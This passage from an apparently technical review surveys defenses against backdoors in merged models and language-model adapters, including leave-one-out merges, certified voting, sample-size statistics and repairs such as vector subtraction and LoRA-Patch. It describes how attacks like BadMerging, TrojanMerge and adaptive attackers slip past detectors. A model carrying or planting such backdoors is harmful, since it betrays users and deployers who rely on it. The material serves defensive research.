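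They also tested an attacker who knew the probe words and trained against the probe. By round 15, the three receivers' scores were 0%, 7% and 17%, all low enough to pass the probe, but the string comparison still rejected the adapter. They did not test an attacker who trained against both checks.

### Using these tests without other receivers

Someone merging downloaded adapters has no other receivers to consult. In the later rounds, some individual receivers scored the malicious adapter below 25%, and a lone defender who got such a score would have no other votes to override it. The defender also can't use strings found by other receivers. Repeating the tests with many probe words and different questions might partly compensate, and a lone defender doesn't need the honest majority that CHORUS assumes. But multiple receivers also draw questions from their own private data, so they are less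 likely to all miss the same problem.

The defender also needs a trusted adapter for the comparison. In CHORUS, each node uses the one it is training, but someone who only merges strangers' models would have to train one on trusted data. The base model might work instead, though Biswas and colleagues did not try that.

A downloaded adapter has finished training, so it probably resembles one from a late round, when the probe is weakest. The string comparison is likely to be more useful, and the defender can run all its prompts at once instead of collecting answers over many rounds. Screening made decentralized training take three to four times as long, but a merge requires screening only once.

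CHORUS would need changes to detect other kinds of backdoor. The attack by Chen and colleagues makes a chat model answer harmful requests, and those answers vary with the request, so there is no fixed refusal to copy or memorize. *ICLScan*, the detector that supplies CHORUS's probe, is for a single defender who can only send prompts to a model, but it too needs an example of the behavior the attacker wants.

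### Leaving out one contributor at a time

Testing every contribution separately can't prove a merge safe, because a merged model's behavior is not the sum of its contributors' behavior. Suppose one unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. Two contributors each raise the input from 0 to 0.6, so the unit outputs zero in each contributor's model. If a merge adds both changes in full, the input is 1.2 and the unit outputs 0.2.

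MergeBackdoor exploits this possibility. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on image and language models with 12 datasets. Attack success was no better than chance before merging and close to 100% afterward. Even the best-informed detectors found nothing wrong with the separate models.

The defender therefore has to test the merge itself. If it misbehaves, merging again without each contributor in turn can help find the cause:

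1. Merge all n models with the intended coefficients.
2. For each contributor, make another merge without that model, keeping the other coefficients the same. For averaging and task arithmetic, this only requires subtracting λ_i Δθ_i from the full merge. TIES has to redo its sign election.
3. Run the same inputs through all n + 1 merged models. Include ordinary inputs, likely trigger phrases, any strings that a scanner found and, for a chat model, harmful requests.
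4. Look for bad behavior that disappears when a particular contributor is missing.

Testing a merge of six models by leaving out one at a time requires seven merged models, including the full merge, and no training. Losing a skill when a model is left out isn't suspicious in itself, since a merge without the only satellite-image model will be worse at satellite images.

Keeping the coefficients fixed avoids a misleading result. In the averaging experiment by Chen and colleagues, the backdoor mostly failed with four models but usually worked with three. A defender who left out an honest model and averaged the other three would strengthen the attack. This also suggests stress-testing the merge with larger coefficients than planned. But large coefficients can make even honest merges misbehave, so the defender would need a trusted merge for comparison.

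No published study appears to have tested this procedure against backdoors in merged models, but earlier results indicate which attacks it would detect. TrojanMerge should be easy to find because its harmful behavior needs no trigger and depends on two malicious models, so leaving out either one should remove most of that behavior. Li and colleagues present the lack of a trigger as an advantage for the attacker, since many defenses look for odd words or visible patches, but it would make the attack easier to detect with this test.

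BadMerging would be much harder to trace, even for a defender who had the trigger. Leaving out the attacker's model barely lowered the attack's success rate when the target class belonged to the attacker's own task, so this test would give little evidence against the attacker. But the rate fell by about 35 percentage points when the target class belonged to another contributor's task, which would be much clearer evidence.

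Leaving out one upload at a time could also miss a backdoor that two uploads share, because one of them always stays in the merge. Leaving out every pair from a six-model merge would take another 15 merges.

Similarly, in federated learning, Fang and colleagues proposed rejecting clients whose models increase the error rate or loss on a trusted validation dataset. A backdoor hardly changes either on ordinary inputs, so a defender looking for one has to add inputs that might reveal it.

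### Voting among smaller merges

Certified ensembles limit a malicious contributor's influence without identifying it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, divide federated clients into groups, train a separate model for each group, and let the models vote on every input. With groups that don't overlap, one malicious client can change only one vote. If the winning class has n_y votes and the runner-up has n_z, the result is safe against

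m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t) / 2⌋

malicious clients, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee holds for any attack, because it assumes the worst about every affected vote. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, 100 of them malicious, Cao and colleagues could guarantee at least 81% accuracy on handwritten digits.

A defender with ten models for the same task could average them in pairs and take a majority vote among the five resulting models. A 5–0 vote would be safe against two malicious contributors, a 4–1 vote against one, and a 3–2 vote against none. The defender would lose much of the convenience of merging, because each prediction would require running five models instead of one.

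Groups can also overlap. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), an earlier version of the method, trains models on random groups of k clients out of n. When every possible group votes, the result is safe against m malicious clients if

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 · C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where p_y and p_z are the vote shares of the top two classes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. For one attacker, this simplifies to a lead greater than 2k/n. With six models merged in pairs, the winner needs a lead of more than two thirds of the votes. With groups of three, the lead would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. Letting the leave-one-out merges vote would therefore guarantee nothing, since the attacker's model is in all but one of them.

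These guarantees mean only that the vote would be the same if the malicious contributors had been honest. A trigger that exploits the base model may also work on merges of models from honest contributors, and then the vote would be stable but wrong. Voting also works poorly when the merged models were trained for different tasks. If only one group contains a traffic-sign model, the other groups can outvote it on every traffic sign.

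### How many tests are enough

Suppose a merged model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs. The chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

With 300 trials and no failures, p is 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/N. These are the numbers of trials without a failure needed for different limits:

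| Failure rate below | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 2.6% for three failures in 300 trials. Cao and colleagues use the same method to estimate vote shares.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Lelle's detector raised none on four clean adapters, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 53%. Even 53% is optimistic, because the detector's threshold was set using the same four adapters.

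Trials must be independent to count separately when estimating a miss rate. In the main experiment, CHORUS caught the malicious adapter in all 216 checks, which would put its miss rate below 1.4% if the checks were independent. But they came from only three training runs, each with one attacker, so they are much weaker evidence than 216 different attacks would be. Likewise, 300 slight rewordings of one prompt don't count as 300 independent trials.

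Testing several merges also requires more trials per merge. A six-model leave-one-out test has seven merges, and each needs 492 trials without a failure to give 95% confidence that all seven have failure rates below 1%, compared with 299 for a single merge.

These limits apply only to the kinds of input the defender tried. Suppose the trigger is one word from a list of 10,000 and works every time. A defender who tries 300 of the words at random has a 3% chance of including it, and will otherwise see 300 clean results. If near misses also work, so that 20 words on the list set off the backdoor, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 46%. If the trigger is an exact two-word phrase, there are about 100 million possibilities, and 300 trials will almost certainly miss it.

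## Removing a backdoor from merged weights

A defender who can't tell which contributor is malicious can still alter the merged model to disable any backdoor it contains. The repair has to reduce the model's response to an unknown trigger without erasing skills that merging has already weakened. Against BadMerging, it also has to fix the weakness in the base model.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the merged model on clean data. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so this doesn't directly train the model to ignore it, and the backdoor fades only if the weight changes happen to disrupt it. Fine-pruning first removes the units that stay almost inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may depend on units that ordinary inputs don't use. Fine-tuning then restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

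A federated server can repair the shared model in the same ways after combining the clients' updates. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, fine-tuning alone failed, but it worked after FLAME had filtered and clipped the updates. When the merged models were trained for different tasks, the defender needs clean data for every task and can't rely on such filters, so the defense depends mostly on the repair.

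Yang and colleagues tried three existing repair methods on merged image models, all using labeled data. ANP prunes units that are sensitive to small changes, AWM masks sensitive weights, and SAU fine-tunes the model on pictures altered to mislead it. When two of the six models being merged had backdoors, the average attack success rate after repair was about 37%, roughly the same as before. Merge Hijacking, the attack on merged language models, also still worked after fine-pruning.

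### Subtracting a known backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues proposed a repair that requires no data from the contributors' tasks. Their method, Injection Backdoor Vector Subtraction, uses a backdoor that the defender makes:

1. Choose a simple trigger, such as a white square, and any labeled image dataset.
2. Fine-tune the base model on that dataset twice, once with a backdoor for this trigger and once without, and compute the backdoor vector.
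3. Subtract a multiple of this vector from the merged model.

With s for the strength of the subtraction, the result is

θ_repaired = θ_merged − s · BV_known

This can work against an unknown trigger because backdoor vectors resemble one another. On three datasets, the cosine similarity between BadMerging and BadNets vectors was 0.50 to 0.67. But the vectors aren't similar enough for subtraction to cancel the attack completely. If two vectors have a similarity of 0.67, subtracting the best multiple of one still leaves 74% of the other's length, and at 0.50 it leaves 87%. The defender also can't calculate the best multiple without knowing the attacker's vector.

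Pawlak and colleagues tested the defense on same-task merges of ten models, one of them backdoored. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The strengthened attack combines five backdoor vectors into one.

| Attack | No defense | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 20.7 | 11.1 |
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 50.7 |
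| Strengthened, CIFAR100 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 94.7 | |
| Strengthened, ImageNet100 | 99.99 | 99.96 | 99.8 | |

Two cells are empty because the published results at s = 0.5 are identical for attacks that combine four and five vectors, which suggests a copying error. Against an attack that combines three vectors, subtraction at s = 0.5 cut the success rate from 79.7% to 47.1% on CIFAR100, but only from 99.7% to 96.4% on ImageNet100.

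The method lowered accuracy only slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points at s = 0.5. But BadMerging still succeeded half the time on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline for later research, not a final solution.

Subtraction worked less well in a later test. *From Parameters to Feature Space* applied it to a merge of six models trained on different tasks, in which the attacker supplied the CIFAR100 model and targeted a class of car. The attack success rate fell from 98.42% to 64.18%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 63.62% to 42.85%. On the larger version of CLIP, subtraction raised the attack success rate from 85.01% to 90.26%. The paper attributes these results to the difficulty of separating the weights behind the backdoor from those that the honest tasks need.

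This experiment merged different tasks from the original and used a strength of 2.0, four times the highest value that Pawlak and colleagues used. The paper reports choosing 2.0 after tuning but gives no results for lower strengths. Lower strengths would probably have preserved more accuracy and more of the backdoor.

Making the backdoor vector took 3.7 hours in that test because it required training two models. But the vector depends on the base model, not the contributors, so a defender could reuse it for every merge with the same base.

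### Masking sensitive weights

Yang and colleagues build the repair into the merge itself. Their method, Defense-Aware Merging, assumes that weights carrying a backdoor are unusually sensitive to perturbations of the input. It learns a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, by repeating four steps:

1. Multiply every task vector by the mask, entry by entry, and merge the results.
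2. Adjust the merging coefficients on unlabeled test images, as AdaMerging does.
3. For each task, search for one small perturbation to add to every image. It stands in for the unknown trigger.
4. Adjust the mask to make predictions confident on both the ordinary and the perturbed images.

Where the mask is zero, the merged model keeps the base model's weight. The paper describes two masks, one for weights where the tasks interfere and one for weights that may carry a backdoor, but the implementation uses a single mask for both.

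The next table compares the defense with Concrete, a merging method that also learns a mask but does not account for backdoors. The merges combine six image models, and the attack is TrojViT. All figures are percentages.

| | Clean accuracy | Attack success, attacked tasks | Attack success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two backdoored models, Concrete | 85.9 | 70.8 | 37.7 |
| Two backdoored models, Defense-Aware Merging | 85.2 | 64.5 | 35.8 |
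| Four backdoored models, Concrete | 86.6 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Four backdoored models, Defense-Aware Merging | 85.9 | 34.0 | 36.1 |

Yang and colleagues report that the defense lowers attack success by 2 to 10 points and accuracy by about 1% on average. On the two attacked tasks in the first merge, the average attack success rate was 33.2% for separate clean models, and the defense removed only about a sixth of the excess over that baseline. On the four attacked tasks in the other merge, the baseline was 22.4%, and the defense removed about half of the excess. Accuracy on car models fell by nearly 6 points in the merge with two backdoored models, much more than the average loss.

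The method may have a weakness in how it trains the mask. Without labels, it can reward predictions for being confident but can't check whether they are correct. A model that confidently assigns every perturbed image to the attacker's target class would score well in step 4.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the base model is clean, so they reset suspicious weights to its values. Against BadMerging, resetting weights could move the merged model back toward the weakness that the trigger exploits. When they added BadMerging to the two merges, the average success rate rose by only 0.6 and 1.1 points, which they count as a successful defense. They did not report results for the same merges without the defense, so it is unclear how much of the attack the defense blocked.

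Another of their experiments suggests a simpler remedy, which is to add a clean model for each of the two attacked tasks and average the weights. This gave an average attack success rate of 29.5%, compared with 35.8% for Defense-Aware Merging without the extra models. Using Defense-Aware Merging with the extra models lowered the rate to 24.5%, with 85.8% accuracy. The attack was TrojViT, and the researchers knew which tasks it affected. A defender without that knowledge would need a second, clean model for every task.

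Defense-Aware Merging took 35 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 44 to 49 minutes for merging first and then applying ANP, AWM or SAU. Its main practical limit is that it requires unlabeled images from every task.

### Training a corrective model

Linear Feature Path Minimization, the method that *From Parameters to Feature Space* presents, treats the repair as one more contribution to the merge. The defender trains a corrective model and blends it with the merged one:

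θ_repaired = (1 − α) θ_merged + α θ_corrective

At α = 0 the merged model is unchanged, and at α = 1 the corrective model replaces it. In terms of task vectors, the blend is ordinary task arithmetic. Training uses 10,000 labeled photos from ImageNet and no images from the contributors' tasks. It works as follows:

1. Find 16 directions, in a feature space of 512 dimensions, that contribute little to classifying ordinary photos. A trigger's effect may be separable along these directions.
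2. Learn a prompt, a short list of extra values fed to the network with each photo. The prompt should push the merged model's features the same way for every photo, as a trigger does, while leaving the photo's normal features alone.
3. Train the corrective model to classify the photos correctly, with and without the prompt. Part of this training averages its features with the merged model's and varies the prompt to make the task as hard as possible.
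4. Blend the two models.

The corrective model starts its main training from a mixture that includes the merged model, so it can keep some of the contributors' skills.

The paper compares this method with subtraction, SAU and two "sharpness-based" methods, SAM and PAM, which train a model to keep its error low when its weights change slightly. The tests merged six models with task arithmetic, and the attack's target was again a class of car. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average clean accuracy, both in percent.

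| Defense | BadMerging | BadMerging, adaptive | LoBAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42 / 63.62 | 99.96 / 62.69 | 86.12 / 58.36 |
| Subtraction | 64.18 / 42.85 | 80.06 / 44.01 | 8.56 / 38.77 |
| SAU | 63.00 / 47.00 | 99.20 / 54.92 | 7.30 / 49.23 |
| SAM | 10.03 / 40.55 | 32.30 / 41.11 | 3.18 / 53.66 |
| PAM | 4.42 / 46.72 | 18.14 / 49.09 | 3.07 / 52.19 |
| Linear Feature Path Minimization | 0.49 / 58.67 | 2.38 / 57.09 | 3.84 / 54.45 |

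BadMerging's trigger fooled an honest contributor's car model 79.31% of the time when that model was used alone. To reach 0.49%, the repair must therefore have fixed much of the base model's weakness as well as the damage from the attacker's weights. In effect, the method adds the later honest training that merging lacks and aims it at a simulated trigger.

The simulated trigger probably accounts for much of the new method's success. SAM and PAM used the same learned prompts in these tests and did about as well as the new method against LoBAM, the attack that uses small adapters. They also sharply reduced BadMerging's success rate, but they lowered accuracy by 17 to 23 points, compared with 5 for the new method.

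Those 5 points were spread unevenly across tasks. Accuracy on everyday objects and scenes hardly changed, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.2% to 45.7%, and on traffic signs from 43.1% to 33.3%. This is likely because the ImageNet photos used for training look more like pictures of everyday objects than like satellite images. A defender who cares about an unusual task should measure accuracy on that task and not rely on the average.

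The adaptive attacker knew how the defense worked. The attacker made the features of triggered pictures harder to separate from those of normal pictures, and trained the backdoor to survive at points between clean and malicious features. This raised the attack's success rate against the defense only from 0.49% to 2.38%. The attacker did not run the complete defense while training the malicious model, which would have been a harder test of the defense.

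The defense also worked on models merged with simple averaging, TIES or DELLA, with an attack success rate of about 1% and an accuracy loss of 3 to 5 points. On the larger version of CLIP, the attack success rate fell from 85.01% to 0.89%. The repair took about 19 minutes on four graphics processors.

### More than one compromised model

An appendix to the same paper describes a merge with two independent attackers. One supplied a CIFAR-100 model and targeted the car task, and the other supplied a house-number model and targeted CIFAR-10. The other two models, for scenes and pets, were clean. The table gives attack success rates for each target task and the average clean accuracy, in percent.

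| Defense | Cars | CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.46 | 94.34 | 68.99 |
| Subtraction | 66.72 | 19.16 | 50.11 |
| PAM | 10.03 | 19.18 | 56.69 |
| Linear Feature Path Minimization | 0.68 | 9.84 | 67.70 |

The 9.84% rate on CIFAR-10 probably means that almost nothing remained of that backdoor. A CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor had a rate of 10.56%, and about a tenth of the pictures show the target class anyway.

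A single repair can therefore handle two unrelated backdoors. But the attackers did not cooperate, and the appendix includes no test of backdoors that reinforce each other.

### When averaging weights also averages features

The corrective training depends on an assumption called cross-task linearity. Write f(θ) for the features that a model with weights θ computes from a picture. The assumption is that

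f((1 − α) θ_merged + α θ_corrective) ≈ (1 − α) f(θ_merged) + α f(θ_corrective)

A model with averaged weights produces roughly the average of the two models' features. If this holds, the defender can train against many possible blends by averaging features, without building each blended model.

Neural networks are not linear, so the two sides differ. The paper bounds the size of the difference by

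α(1 − α) · C · ‖θ_corrective − θ_merged‖² / 2

where C is the largest curvature of the features along the straight line between the two models. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. With a single weight and f(θ) = θ², for example, C is 2. Halfway between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the true value is 1, while the average of the values at the two ends is 2. The difference is 1, and the bound is also 0.25 × 2 × 4 / 2 = 1.

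The bound is small when the two models are close together, when the path between them has little curvature, or when α is near 0 or 1. The factor α(1 − α)/2 falls from 0.125 at α = 0.5 to 0.045 at α = 0.9, so the method concentrates its training on values of α between 0.9 and 1.

The assumption holds over a narrower range than the theory needs. Before the main training it held along the whole path, but afterward it held only for α between about 0.6 and 1. The BadMerging results use α = 0.5, which is outside that range, so the linearity argument doesn't fully explain the low success rates, even though they were measured.

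The paper also reports that curvature fell from 5.47 to 0.22 during training while the squared distance between the models grew about twentyfold, so their product stayed roughly constant. But the paper measured the curvature of the training loss at the corrective model, whereas the bound concerns the curvature of the features along the entire path.

### Attack success along the whole path

A defender has to choose α without knowing the trigger, so can't see which value removes the backdoor. Path-ASR measures how much this choice matters. It is the attack success rate averaged over every α from 0 to 1:

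Path-ASR = ∫₀¹ ASR(α) dα

Suppose a defense lowers an attack's success rate in a straight line from 100% at α = 0 to zero at α = 0.4 and keeps it there. Its Path-ASR is 20%. If the straight line reaches zero only at α = 1, the Path-ASR is 50%, even though the attack's success rate at α = 1 is zero in both cases. Linear Feature Path Minimization had the lowest Path-ASR of the methods tested, against both BadMerging and LoBAM.

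A low value means a poorly chosen α is less likely to leave the backdoor working. The metric doesn't measure accuracy, so a repair that ruined the model could still score well. It also counts every α equally, including values that no defender would use. Someone deciding whether to release a merge therefore also needs the success rate and accuracy at the chosen α.

### Steering language-model adapters

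The evidence for Defense-Aware Merging, subtraction and Linear Feature Path Minimization comes entirely from CLIP image classifiers. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defend language models against malicious adapters, but they tested one adapter at a time and never a merge.

LoRA-Patch changes the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. It targets backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests. For each layer, the defender averages the activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtracts the average for harmless ones. This difference, the "refusal direction", reflects how the model distinguishes requests it should refuse. In an experiment on Llama 3.1, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much more than a clean adapter did.

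The defender computes the refusal direction with and without the suspect adapter, then changes each activation h in the last eight layers to

h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. The first addition pushes the model back toward refusing, and the second adjusts that push for how the adapter has changed the model.

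Huo and colleagues used adapters trained on grade-school math problems, with five kinds of backdoor. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate, then accuracy on math problems, both in percent.

| Defense | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 72.3 | 73.7 / 70.6 | 78.2 / 59.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.4 / 69.4 | 72.7 / 69.5 | 78.6 / 58.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 80.2 / 71.9 | 75.0 / 68.7 | 75.8 / 59.1 |
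| LoRA-Patch | 39.0 / 70.3 | 40.2 / 69.2 | 50.1 / 57.4 |

Fine-tuning and fine-pruning barely helped. LoRA-Patch did much better with little loss of accuracy, but the backdoors still worked 39% to 50% of the time. It was weaker on adapters trained for commonsense questions, where the backdoor success rate for Mistral fell only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

The result depends on the choice of layers. Applying the same change to the middle layers of Llama 3 eliminated the attack but also reduced math accuracy to zero. The harmless prompts don't need to be math problems, since general instructions worked at least as well in most tests. Building the patch took about 15 seconds.

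Huo and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the adapter to preserve the base model's refusal directions. LoRA-Patch had cut attack success by an average of 55.6% of its original value in the earlier tests, but cut it by only 21.5% against this attacker. With the simplest trigger, this attacker's success rate after patching was 61%, compared with 21% in the earlier tests.

A defender could compute the same directions for a merged model, since the method only compares a suspect model with a trusted base. Doing this after merging would make sense, because a malicious model like the one by Chen and colleagues looks safe until then. But merging benign models can also weaken refusals, so a shifted direction would not prove that someone planted a backdoor. LoRA-Patch is also unsuitable for the planted refusals that CHORUS targets, because it pushes the model toward refusing.
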